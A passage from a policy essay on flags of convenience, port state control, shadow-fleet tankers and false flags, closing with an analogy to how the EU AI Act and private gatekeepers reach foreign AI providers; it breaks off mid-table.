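Liberia opened its register in 1948 with help from a company founded by Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State. Owners could register ships in New York without dealing with anyone in Liberia, and by the late 1960s Liberia had the largest merchant fleet in the world. An American company, International Registries, later ran the register until the end of 1999, when the Liberian government replaced it with another American firm. By then International Registries had built up a second register, for the Marshall Islands, which it still runs. The companies that manage the two registers are both based near Washington, according to the *Request for Comments Concerning Order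 of Investigation* (2025), a submission by the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' main trade association.

A country can hire a company to run its ship register, so it needs little maritime experience to open one. If the company falls out with the government, it can offer its customers a different flag.

Traditional maritime countries lost many ships to open registers, and some responded by creating second registers, which let owners keep the national flag but hire foreign sailors at lower wages. Norway opened one in 1987, Denmark in 1988 and Germany in 1989. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, Portugal's second register, in Madeira, had 36 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much weight ships can carry) at the start of 2025, more than Denmark's (25 million) or Norway's (19 million).

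The largest open registers are far bigger. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) gives these figures for 1 January 2026:

| Register | Million deadweight tons | Share of world fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 18% |
| Panama | 350 | 14% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 13% |
| World | about 2,500 | 100% |

Liberia's register has grown especially fast since 2018, while Panama's has stayed about the same size over the past decade. Open registers' combined share of world tonnage depends on which registers count as open. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German research institute ISL, attributes 55% to the ten largest open registers. The International Chamber of Shipping, which also counts Singapore as open, reaches about 60% with only six registers.

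At the start of 2025, about 70% of the world's shipping tonnage was registered outside the owner's country, including 88% of Greek-owned tonnage and 77% of American-owned tonnage.

### What owners saved and what registers earned

Lower crew costs explain much of the appeal of open registries. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that the crew of an American-flag ship cost about $13,650 a day, compared with about $2,590 on a foreign-flag ship, a difference of about $4 million a year per ship. The gap is smaller for most other countries because the United States still requires mainly American crews.

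Owners also paid less tax. An open register typically charges a fixed amount based on a ship's size and doesn't tax the profits from international voyages. In the early decades, owners could save on safety and crew accommodation too, because Panama and Liberia had few officials to check either.

The registers earned little from each ship. In its first years, Liberia charged $1.20 a ton to register and ten cents a ton each year, so the owner of a ship of 10,000 net tons would have paid $12,000 at the start and $1,000 a year afterwards. Even if fees are now many times higher, they are small compared with the millions an owner can save on crew. A register could therefore attract more owners by relaxing a costly rule than by cutting its fees.

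Registry income could matter a great deal to a poor country. Liberia's register supplied a large part of the government's official revenue during the country's civil wars. In 2001 United Nations investigators reported that some of this money had gone, on the government's instructions, to a company involved in smuggling arms to Liberia. The register operated from the United States, so shipowners could keep using the flag while the Liberian state was collapsing.

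### The attempt to require a genuine link

Lawyers first tried to limit open registers by requiring a real connection between ship and state. In 1956 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts treaties, proposed that countries should have to recognise a ship's nationality only if the ship had a "genuine link" with its flag state. Governments adopted the phrase in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas but dropped the words about recognition. The convention required flag states to control their ships effectively but set no consequence for failing to do so. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea kept the phrase and also set no penalty for a missing link.

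International courts did not define the "genuine link" required between a ship and its flag state. The first case, in 1960, concerned the safety committee of the IMO's predecessor. That organization's founding treaty reserved at least eight of the committee's fourteen seats for the largest "ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third by registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but the other members elected neither. The International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that registered tonnage was the correct measure, so it saw no need to decide whether Liberia and Panama had a genuine link with their ships.

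The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave a clearer ruling in 1999. Two years earlier Guinea had seized the *Saiga*, a tanker that was selling fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but it had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager and a Ukrainian crew. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality without a genuine link. The tribunal disagreed, holding that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties and does not give other states grounds to challenge a registration. It ordered Guinea to pay Saint Vincent about $2.1 million.

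The opposite ruling might have cast doubt on the nationality of most of the world's tonnage. It would also have relied on a poor test, because an owner's address is weak evidence of how well a flag state supervises the ship. A small country can hire surveyors in foreign ports and remove ships that fail inspection from its registry. But the ruling left other states with few ways to respond to a flag state that could control its ships and chose not to.

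Developing countries also tried to phase out open registers through UNCTAD. Many of them supplied cargo and sailors but had few ships, and they hoped the change would move ships to their own flags. Shipowning countries and the countries with open registers resisted. The resulting 1986 convention let each flag state choose whether to require some national ownership or some national crew, and largely let it decide how much.

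The convention's rules on management were more useful. An owner based abroad would have needed a representative in the flag state who could receive legal papers and answer for the owner's responsibilities. The flag state was also supposed to ensure that those running the ship could pay for the kinds of damage to third parties that shipowners normally insure against. Most proposals for agent registries have similar aims.

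The convention never came into force because few governments had a reason to join. It accepted open registers, which some governments had wanted to abolish. Countries with large fleets risked losing ships if they added conditions that others did not, and several were relaxing their own crew rules at the time. Countries with few ships gained little by joining. Liberia, which has a large open register, joined in 2005, which suggests that the convention posed little threat to such registers.

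### Losses and detentions by flag

The early safety record of open registers was poor. The *Torrey Canyon* flew the Liberian flag, and so did the *Argo Merchant*, wrecked off Massachusetts in 1976, and the *Amoco Cadiz*, which spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany in 1978. Liberia had many tankers, so three wrecks do not show that its accident rate was high. But they damaged the flag's reputation, and during the 1970s Liberia introduced regular safety inspections and began to turn away older ships.

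In *Flag States and Safety* (2002), Tony Alderton and Nik Winchester of Cardiff University found that flags of convenience as a group had a worse accident record than national flags between 1997 and 1999. Records varied widely within the group, and the newest registers tended to do worst.

Total losses of ships are now too rare to compare most flags reliably. The insurer Allianz counted 27 in 2024, down from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. The 2024 figure is about one loss for every 4,000 ships. At that rate, a register of 200 ships that were twice as dangerous as average would lose one only about every ten years on average, so three or four years without a loss would be very weak evidence that a register's ships were safe.

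Port inspections provide much more data. Inspectors can detain a foreign ship until its owner repairs serious defects, and countries share the results through regional groups. The Paris MoU covers 27 countries, mostly in Europe, and the Tokyo MoU covers much of the Asia-Pacific region. The table shows detentions per 100 inspections from 2023 to 2025, calculated from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List*.

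| Flag | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| **Large open registers** | | |
| Bahamas | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Malta | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Marshall Islands | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Liberia | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Panama | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| **Traditional maritime countries** | | |
| Norway | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Greece | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| **Smaller open registers** | | |
| Palau | 11.6 | 16.7 |
| Togo | 13.1 | 21.0 |
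| Comoros | 23.2 | 14.5 |
| Tanzania | 28.8 | 20.4 |
| Cameroon | 31.9 | 23.9 |

In ports covered by the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, inspectors were about ten times as likely to detain a ship from Cameroon as one from the Marshall Islands. Both countries run open registers, so openness alone cannot explain the difference. Among other open registers, the Bahamas and Malta have detention rates close to those of Greece and the United Kingdom. Liberia and Panama have higher rates, and Panama's rate in Europe is more than four times Norway's.

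These rates are an imperfect measure of safety. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so they pay closer attention to flags with bad records. The ships that visit a region may also differ from the rest of a flag's fleet. For example, inspectors detained 1.8% of the Dutch ships they inspected in ports under the Paris agreement, but 6.4% of those they inspected in ports under the Tokyo agreement. Ships that avoid well-policed ports hardly appear in the data. Gabon's register grew faster than any other in 2024 by taking in tankers that carry sanctioned oil, yet Gabon is not on the latest Paris lists, which leave out flags with fewer than 30 inspections in three years.

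### How to read the official lists

The Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists, from best to worst. All five large open registers in the table are on the white list that took effect in July 2026, and all five smaller ones are on the black list. A flag can qualify for the white list with an ordinary record, although shipowners often cite the list as proof of quality.

The Paris MoU puts a flag on its white list if the flag's detention rate is low enough to be fairly sure that the true rate is below 7%. For Panama, with 5,731 inspections, the limit was 369 detentions, or 6.4%. It had 338, or 5.9%, and qualified. The overall rate for all flags was 4.18% in 2025 (Paris MoU, 2026), so Panama was on the white list with a higher detention rate than the average for all flags.

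The margin is much wider for flags with few inspections. India had one detention in 45 inspections, a rate of 2.2%, but it is on the grey list because 45 inspections are too few to rule out a true rate of 7%. South Korea is also on the grey list, with a detention rate of 4.1%. A grey-listed flag may therefore have a lower detention rate than Panama.

The International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* (2026) is the industry's own assessment of flags, based on 19 criteria. Six come from port inspections, and seven record whether the country has joined the main treaties. The others include the average age of the fleet and attendance at IMO meetings. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama each have at most one negative mark.

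This result is limited evidence of high standards, because a government can join treaties and send delegates to London without supervising its ships well, as the Chamber more or less acknowledges. The table also does not mark a flag down for failing to qualify for Qualship 21, the US Coast Guard's quality programme. Liberia qualified nine times between 2011 and 2024 but lost that status from July 2025 because of its detention record in American ports. Owners can still use the table as a warning against a flag that fails on many criteria, which is its stated purpose.

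### Whether registers raced to the bottom

Dale Murphy's *The Structure of Regulatory Competition* (2004) presents ship registration as a case of countries competing by relaxing their rules. The evidence is strongest for crews and taxes, where the traditional maritime countries followed the open registers. Norway, Denmark and Germany let owners hire cheaper foreign sailors. The International Chamber of Shipping says that most wealthy countries, except the United States, have since largely removed their restrictions on foreign crews.

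Shipping taxes also fell. The Netherlands in 1996 and the United Kingdom in 2000 let shipping companies pay tax based on fleet size instead of profits, which usually means paying much less. When about 140 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large multinationals in 2021, they exempted most income from international shipping.

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), Elizabeth DeSombre found that open registers first attracted ships with low safety standards, then raised those standards when ports, unions and others began to exclude or penalise the worst ships. DeSombre doubts that the registers reached the level of the strictest traditional flags, and so describes a race to the middle. Samuel Barrows, in *Racing to the Top... at Last* (2009), also argues that port inspections gave registers a reason to improve.

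The reason was commercial. A day in detention can cost an owner far more than a year's registration fee, and inspectors check all ships under a flag more often when that flag has many detentions. Companies that hire ships also check inspection records. A large register that accepts one dangerous ship therefore risks annoying thousands of good customers, while a register with few ships and no reputation has little to lose.

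In 2026, shipowners reacted strongly to how Chinese ports treated Panama-flagged ships. China had increased its inspections of these ships after Panama's Supreme Court cancelled a Hong Kong company's contract to run two ports on the canal. A US congressional commission counted about 140 inspections in May, up from an average of 21 a month, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China’s Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships*. More than 80 ships left Panama's register in April and another 150 in May. Many went to the Bahamas or the Marshall Islands, as The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* reported in July.

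China denied retaliating and said Panama-flagged ships had been involved in accidents with fishing boats. If the commission is right, Panama's detention figures for 2026 will partly reflect a political dispute. Detentions put pressure on registers to remove unsafe ships, but a government can also use them to punish another country for a court ruling.

Large registers may have good records because, like P&I clubs, they can turn bad ships away. Those ships may just move to a less strict register. Pierre Cariou and François-Charles Wolff (2011) studied inspections in Indian Ocean ports and found that ships in poor condition were more likely to change flag.

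Recent figures suggest that such ships have many flags to choose from. In the Tokyo MoU lists, inspections of ships flying Tanzania's flag rose from 146 in 2022–24 to 279 in 2023–25, and inspections of those flying São Tomé and Príncipe's rose from 85 to 225. Both flags have the lowest rating. UNCTAD reports that some minor registers have grown quickly, apparently because of the shadow fleet, the tankers that carry sanctioned oil under obscure or false flags, and that sanctioned ships now change flag about twice as fast as before.

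But bad ships moving elsewhere cannot explain all of the improvement. In 2000 Paris inspectors detained more than 9% of the ships they inspected, over twice the current rate. Total losses of ships also fell worldwide. Better ships and navigation equipment account for some of this, but such large falls would have been unlikely if the registers holding most of the tonnage had kept lowering their standards.

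The main improvement came before the latest lists. The overall Paris detention rate has stayed near 4% in recent years, and the number of ships banned from the region's ports rose to 19 in 2025. Over three years, inspectors detained ships from the ten flags on the Paris black list 397 times in 2,424 inspections, a rate of 16%. These flags cover a small part of world shipping, but the owner of a neglected ship needs only one of them to accept it.

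### Wages and the seafarers' unions

Open registers let owners replace Norwegian, British or American sailors with lower-paid crews from countries such as the Philippines and India. Many sailors in rich countries lost their jobs, and sailors in poorer countries gained work that often paid well by local standards.

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a worldwide group of transport unions, has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948. For four days in December 1958, its members refused to handle ships flying these flags. The campaign has not achieved its original aim of returning ships to the flags of their owners' countries, but the ITF found another way to put pressure on owners. If a ship has no wage agreement that the ITF accepts, dockworkers in a union port may refuse to unload it, and the delay can cost the owner more than better pay would.

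Many owners have therefore signed ITF agreements. The International Chamber of Shipping says that crew from developing countries generally earn more on open-register ships with these agreements than on ships under their own national flags. Wages on national registers in countries such as India and Bangladesh often follow local rates or the international minimum, which is $690 a month in basic pay for an able seafarer in 2026. The Chamber represents employers and so has an interest in making this comparison, but the ITF's rates are well above the minimum.

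The ITF says the campaign is meant to protect sailors from exploitation. The Chamber complains that owners must also contribute to union welfare funds, that the ITF ignores low pay under national flags, and that its list of 45 flags of convenience includes Cyprus, France and Germany. Even if these complaints are fair, owners might not have raised wages without the threat of a boycott. The higher wages on open-register ships are better evidence of the power of port unions than of the standards registers chose to set.

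Governments set common minimum standards in the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which came into force in 2013. It covers contracts, rest, food, medical care and the journey home, and port inspectors can enforce it on foreign ships. The Chamber points to a 2024 inspection campaign on wages and contracts, in which only 0.78% of inspections in Europe and about 0.3% in Asia led to detention for labour problems. This suggests that most owners have their paperwork in order and pay what they promised, but it doesn't show that the pay was good. Inspectors also still commonly find problems with living and working conditions. In 2025, health protection, medical care, welfare and social security made up 10% of all the defects that Paris inspectors recorded, not far behind ships' structure and electrical systems at 11.6%.

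Sailors suffer most when an owner runs out of money and leaves them on board without wages or a ticket home. The ITF counted more than 3,100 abandoned sailors on 312 ships in 2024. The convention requires insurance for such cases and makes the flag state responsible for getting the crew home if the owner does not. That responsibility helps only if the flag state accepts the ship as its own. In early 2025 the crew of the *Melenia*, a tanker under Djibouti's flag, ran out of fuel after the ship was abandoned for the third time in two years, and Djibouti disowned the ship.

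### The American inquiry

The Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean trade with the United States, opened an inquiry into flags of convenience in May 2025. In *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025), the Commission accepts that many countries take great care over registration, but accuses others of a "race to the bottom" in which they earn fees by registering ships with little or no oversight. It also says that flags of convenience allow unsafe conditions, low wages and tax avoidance, and that careful owners bear higher costs as a result.

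Louis Sola, then chairman of the Federal Maritime Commission, said in *Statement of Chairman Louis E. Sola on FMC Investigation* that unscrupulous owners look for registers with little interest in compliance, and that smugglers move from one such register to the next.

The Commission supported its accusation with weak evidence. It cited the *Dali*, the container ship that destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, and described the ship as registered in the Marshall Islands and flagged in Singapore. The Marshall Islands replied that this was wrong. Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Federal Maritime Commission flags of convenience investigation advances* (2025) confirms that the *Dali* had left the Marshall Islands register in 2016 and was registered in Singapore when it hit the bridge. Even if the ship had still been on the Marshall Islands register, one accident would be little evidence about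 the standards of a register with thousands of ships.

The Commission received about 40 comments. Seafarers' unions from several countries supported the inquiry in nearly identical letters, while Cyprus and the shipowners objected to the ITF's definition of a flag of convenience.

Liberia's register asked the Commission to stop using the phrase "flag of convenience". According to FreightWaves' *Liberian flag challenges 'flags of convenience'*, it proposed calling registers "international" if they accept foreign owners and "national" if they do not. Either kind could be a "flag of non-compliance" if it ignored the rules. This classification fits the detention figures better than the usual split between open and closed registers. Liberia would also benefit from the change, because it would no longer share a label with Cameroon.

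Liberia made a misleading comparison when it noted that it was on the Paris white list while 13 national flags were on the grey list. Some of those flags are grey mainly because they have few ships to inspect, and several have lower detention rates than Liberia.

Liberia also suggested new requirements for registers, including joining an agreement to share information on ships that evade sanctions, setting up a sanctions compliance department, and opening an office in the United States. Such rules could keep out careless registers, but they would also cost Liberia's American manager very little and its smaller rivals much more. An established register may well support higher standards when they protect its market share.

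According to Tono's *Flags of Convenience Part Two*, the Commission could charge ships up to $1 million per voyage, limit how often they sail to the United States, or have ships under certain flags refused entry to American ports. Tono, who writes for the campaign group Global Financial Integrity, would prefer a worldwide register of the people who ultimately own each ship, which ports could check before letting the ship in. Existing IMO numbers trace ownership only to the registered owner, which may be a shell company.

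By mid-2026 the Commission had not used these powers against any flag. In *Testimony of Chairman DiBella Before Congress*, its new chairman, DiBella, said the Commission was still reviewing the comments and deciding what to do next. In July DiBella also defended Panama's ships against the Chinese inspections, because those ships carry a meaningful share of American trade. Given that dependence, acting against the largest open registers would hurt American trade much more than refusing ships from the small ones with the worst records.

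## Whether ports can discipline foreign flags

A ship from a lax register still has to load and unload somewhere. The flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over its ships on the high seas, but a ship in a foreign port is inside another country's territory, and that country can set conditions for using the port. This is the basis of port state control. If port state control works, country C in the invented case might be able to protect its residents from agents registered in B without B's help. C would first have to find something that agents need as much as ships need ports.

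### How port inspections began

In 1978 several western European maritime authorities drew up a memorandum in The Hague, mainly to enforce labour standards on foreign ships. That March, just before it took effect, the Liberian-flagged supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* suffered a steering failure, ran aground and lost its entire cargo. According to the Paris MoU's own short history, the public outcry led governments to inspect ships for safety and pollution as well.

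Fourteen countries signed the Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) in Paris in January 1982 and began inspecting ships under it in July. The agreement now has 27 members, but Russia's membership is suspended, according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*.

Compensation for the spill took much longer. French claimants sued in Chicago, where a court held the shipowner's American parent company liable in 1984, but the final decision on damages came in 1992. The court found that the companies had neglected the steering gear, the kind of fault an inspector might have noticed before the accident.

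### How an inspection works

Suppose a 14-year-old oil tanker is on its way to Rotterdam.

1. A shared European database calculates the ship's risk profile. UK P&I Club lists the factors as the ship's type, flag, classification society and operating company, along with its past deficiencies and detentions. The database updates the result every day.
2. The profile determines how often authorities must inspect the ship. The Danish Maritime Authority gives the intervals as six months for a high-risk ship, one year for a standard-risk ship and three years for a low-risk ship. When the interval has passed, the next port must inspect.
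3. An inspector boards without warning, reads the ship's certificates and the crew's papers, and looks over the ship. If something seems wrong, the inspector examines it in more detail and may ask the crew to start the emergency fire pump or lower a lifeboat. Older tankers get a fuller inspection in any case.
4. The inspector records each deficiency and sets a deadline for repairing it. If a defect is clearly dangerous, the port detains the ship until the owner repairs it, or lets it sail only as far as a repair yard.
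5. The result goes into the database, where it counts against the ship, its operating company and its flag.

A ship's flag affects its owner's costs by changing how often the ship must be inspected. Under the scoring rules introduced in 2011, a ship with five points is high-risk. An oil tanker more than 12 years old gets three points, two for its type and one for its age. A flag low on the black list adds two more, while a flag on the white list adds none. Switching from a white-list flag to that black-list flag would therefore make the tanker high-risk and double its compulsory inspections.

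If each inspection carried a 10% chance of a five-day detention, and each lost day cost $30,000, the owner's expected loss would rise from $15,000 to $30,000 a year. A ship with a white-listed flag and a clean record could qualify for the three-year inspection interval, reducing the expected loss to $5,000 a year.

Authorities can also ban a ship from every port in the region. Under the 2011 rules, a ship with a black-listed flag faced a ban after its third detention in three years. The first ban lasted at least three months, and later ones lasted longer. In 2025 inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 of 16,474 inspections, or 60%, and detained ships 688 times, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* (2026). Authorities issued 19 bans that year, fewer than three for every hundred detentions. Fire safety accounted for 16.8% of all deficiencies, and fire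 doors alone for 3.1%, according to the Paris MoU (2026).

### Ships from countries outside the treaties

A treaty normally binds only the countries that have joined it, so a shipowner might try to avoid a safety treaty by registering in a country that never did. The Paris agreement prevents this by requiring port authorities to ensure that ships from countries outside the treaty receive "no more favourable treatment" than others (Tractatenblad, 1996).

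An inspector in Rotterdam measures every ship against the treaties the Netherlands has joined. The flag state does not have to agree, because the ship chose to enter the port. A ship whose flag state has not joined a treaty may even face a longer inspection, because it lacks the certificates that would let the inspector skip some checks.

The clause is limited because each authority applies only treaties that its own country has joined, so a substandard ship can still trade between ports in countries that have joined few of them. But the owner cannot trade with Europe on easier terms by choosing a different flag. A similar rule for agents would make B's $200 certificate irrelevant in country C.

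### Whether inspections make ships safer

In *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008), Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied about 4,000 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found 63% fewer deficiencies when a ship was inspected again. Part of that fall may have happened without the first inspection, because a ship caught in unusually bad condition will tend to look better next time. Ships whose owners stopped sending them to Sweden also drop out of the data.

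Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses (2007) looked at accidents instead of deficiencies. They matched more than 180,000 inspections from several regions with accident records from 1999 to 2004, and estimated that each inspection reduced the probability of a very serious accident by about 5%. If 10,000 ships each had a 1% chance of such an accident in a year, inspecting all of them once would prevent about five of the 100 expected accidents. Inspectors did not choose ships at random, so this estimate depends on how well the statistical model accounted for differences between ships.

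Officials make stronger claims. *History • Mission*, from the German flag authority Deutsche Flagge, says the constant threat of inspection makes owners take better care of their ships. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* cites the falling accident rate in the Asia-Pacific region, and its strong correlation with the detention rate, as proof that inspections have helped remove bad ships. But both rates would also fall if owners bought newer ships.

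The better studies suggest that inspections have a useful but modest effect on ships that return repeatedly to the same ports, but they provide little evidence about ships whose owners deliberately keep them out of those ports.

### The size of the shadow fleet

The shadow fleet's tankers are mostly old, and their oil comes mainly from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The insurer Allianz has estimated the fleet at about 600 tankers, or 17% of the world total, and linked it to more than 50 incidents. The incident count is worrying but does not give an accident rate, which would require a fixed period and a comparison with other tankers of the same age.

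Estimates for Russia alone are at least as high. The British government said in July that more than 700 vessels carried three quarters of Russia's sanctioned oil (Cook, 2026, *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker*). France's defence minister put the shadow fleet's share of all Russian oil exports at 80% (EU Insider, *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*).

Most of these tankers can avoid European inspectors. Many load at Primorsk and Ust-Luga, Russian ports on the Baltic, then pass Denmark on their way to buyers outside Europe. Some transfer their cargo to another ship at sea. A spill could still reach Danish or German beaches, even if the tanker had never called at a port in either country.

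### Changing flags and inventing them

When a register removes one of these tankers, the owner can often find another flag within days. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how Liberia removed tankers belonging to the Russian state company Sovcomflot and Gabon accepted them soon afterwards. Intershipping Services, a private company in the United Arab Emirates, ran Gabon's register. Britain and the EU sanctioned the company in July 2025.

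Larger registers have become stricter. Panama has removed more than 650 vessels since 2019 and says it will no longer register tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. Thirteen registers share information on ships they have refused or removed. RUSI counts this as progress but notes that smaller registers, including those of Cameroon, Comoros and Sierra Leone, take the ships that others remove.

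The governments behind these flags may earn very little from them. About 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands register in 2024, yet the country expected to earn only NZ$66,000 a year from its whole register. A government earning so little might give up the business if other countries pressed it, but another small register could then take the ships.

Some owners skip registration and fly a false flag, meaning that the country concerned never accepted the ship. The IMO describes several ways of doing this:

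- An owner keeps using a flag after the registration has ended.
- Fraudsters set up a convincing website, pose as a country's official ship registry and sell certificates.
- Someone sends forged papers to the IMO to obtain a genuine identification number.
- The crew alters the ship's tracking signal so that it appears to be a different vessel.

Ships have claimed the nationality of even countries with no international register (The Maritime Executive, *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together*, 2026). The landlocked Kyrgyz Republic warned the IMO about ships using its flag (The Maritime Executive, *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag*). Some tankers have taken the identities of scrapped ships, which led Norwegian owners of such ships to complain (The Maritime Executive, *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels*).

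The IMO's legal committee set up a study group on the problem, which reported in April 2024. A later working group found loopholes that fraudsters may be exploiting in the identification number schemes. A permanent number may therefore fail to keep a ship traceable, because its reliability depends on the checks made before it is issued.

The number of ships the IMO has identified as flying false flags has continued to rise, from 529 by April 2026 to 587 by late November, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Part of the increase may come from better reporting. Ship & Bunker adds that fuel suppliers can no longer rely on a ship's certificate of registry and risk sanctions themselves if they supply the wrong ship.

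In April the IMO's legal committee approved its guidelines on ship registration, a year earlier than planned. They cover checks on applicants, ownership records and oversight, and the IMO calls them the first international framework for ship registration (PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines*). But they are not binding, and the registers that attract these tankers are less likely to follow them than honest registers are.

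Insurance papers can be false too. Ro Marine, based in Norway, issued documents that appeared to show liability cover for oil tankers but had no financial backing or official approval. RUSI warns that if a register does not check who the insurer is, the country where spilled oil comes ashore may have to pay for the damage.

### What coastal states have tried

A foreign ship may pass through a country's coastal waters without permission, as long as its passage is "innocent". Further out, another state's warship can normally stop it only if the flag state agrees or the ship seems to be stateless.

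Britain began by asking tankers in the English Channel for proof of insurance. Officials had challenged 343 ships by July 2025, according to RUSI, but answering is voluntary. In August 2025 the *Blue*, a sanctioned tanker flying a false flag of Benin, sailed past Ireland instead, apparently to avoid the request. Its owner paid for some extra fuel, but the oil still went to India.

Estonia went further in April 2025 and detained the *Kiwala*, which flew Djibouti's flag, because Djibouti had no record of the ship. Russia has responded to such measures by sending a fighter jet to escort one tanker, the *Jaguar*, and by detaining a Greek-owned tanker that was leaving an Estonian port.

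Boardings became much more common in 2026. British marines boarded the Cameroon-flagged *Smyrtos* in the Channel on 14 June (The Maritime Executive, *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). By the end of August, EU naval missions had boarded six tankers (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). France released one tanker in February after its owner paid a penalty of several million euros (ABC News, *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean*, 2026).

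Two recent boardings show that a navy may be able to do little once it is on board. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker* (2026) reports that on 13 November EU forces boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false, and let it sail on. On 1 December Spanish commandos boarded the *Soufia 1* off Oman, photographed its documents, established that it had no nationality, and let it go too.

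gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the right to check a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize it for breaking sanctions. Countries disagree about this. Some think any state may enforce its laws against a stateless ship, while others want a further connection, such as a crime against their own law.

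On 4 December, France, Britain and their partners promised to board ships more often and check their insurance more closely. The agreement creates no new legal power to seize ships (gCaptain, *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings*, 2026).

These measures have raised the cost of running a shadow tanker, but probably not enough to stop the trade. European countries have seized more than a dozen tankers this year, roughly 2% of a fleet of 600 or 700. A 2% chance of losing a $30 million tanker would cost its owner an expected $600,000 a year. An extra dollar a barrel on one cargo of 700,000 barrels would more than pay for that. Some owners also get their ships back, which lowers the expected loss.

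Owners are also adapting. Ukraine has warned that more tankers are switching to the Russian flag, which removes the legal ground for boarding them as stateless, and Russia's navy now escorts some ships. The switch helps potential victims by making a real government answerable for the ship, but Russia seems unlikely to help European claimants collect damages.

Lawyers have proposed a way to act against tankers whose flags are genuine. They argue that a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction depends on its willingness to control its ships, so a country that knowingly shelters dangerous tankers cannot object when other countries act against them. The tanker would keep its nationality, but other countries could enforce their laws against it too. The lawyers cite precedents such as France's refusal in 1854 to recognise a Swiss maritime flag because Switzerland had no coast from which to control its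 ships.

The *Saiga* judgment of 1999 is an obstacle to the proposal because the tribunal treated a report to the flag state as the only remedy for poor control. Supporters reply that the judgment protects a ship's registration but not the flag state's monopoly on enforcement. Even if they are right, a coastal state would have to prove that the flag state was unwilling to act, not just careless or misled by the company running its register.

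RUSI proposes putting pressure on registers instead of ships. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, already assesses countries and publishes their failings. RUSI wants it to assess their ship registers too. A poor assessment can make it harder for a whole country to do business with foreign banks, which could cost a small government far more than it earns from tankers. The same approach could work against country B if it earned little from registering agents.

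### The EU's rules for foreign AI providers

Where a ship needs ports, an AI agent needs customers, payments, computing power and access to websites. The EU's AI Act relies on the need for customers. Article 2 covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. As with ships in port, registering elsewhere does not exempt them.

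Officials still need someone in their own jurisdiction to deal with. Since August 2025, a developer outside the EU has had to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there, unless the model is free, open-source and below the threshold for "systemic risk". The representative keeps the technical documents and answers questions from the EU's AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the office why. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine these developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

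For high-risk systems, the Act comes closer to a port inspection. An importer must check that a foreign provider has done the required tests, prepared the documents and appointed a representative, and must not sell the system otherwise. The EU has postponed these requirements, along with others. A provider that sells directly over the internet may have no importer to make these checks.

The AI Act does not make the representative pay for damage. A separate EU directive on defective products lets an injured person claim from the importer or representative of a foreign manufacturer, which gives some victims a local defendant. The directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so the dental clinic could not use it to recover its lost income.

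If country C were in the EU, the AI Act might well cover the wholesaler's company in B. But the company would not need a representative or insurance, because its agent is not high-risk.

Experience with data-protection law suggests that such rules work on firms that want European customers. At the end of March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored access about four weeks later.

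Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web, had no office in the EU and sold mainly to American police. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview denied that European law applied to it, and the Dutch regulator began considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Like a shadow tanker, Clearview could affect people in Europe without needing anything that a regulator there could withhold.

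### Private companies as gatekeepers

Companies that provide agents with essential services can also turn them away, often faster than a government could.

| Gatekeeper | Who checks | What it can refuse | How a deployer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks | The merchant's bank, under the network's rules | Card payments | Use cryptocurrency or bank transfers |
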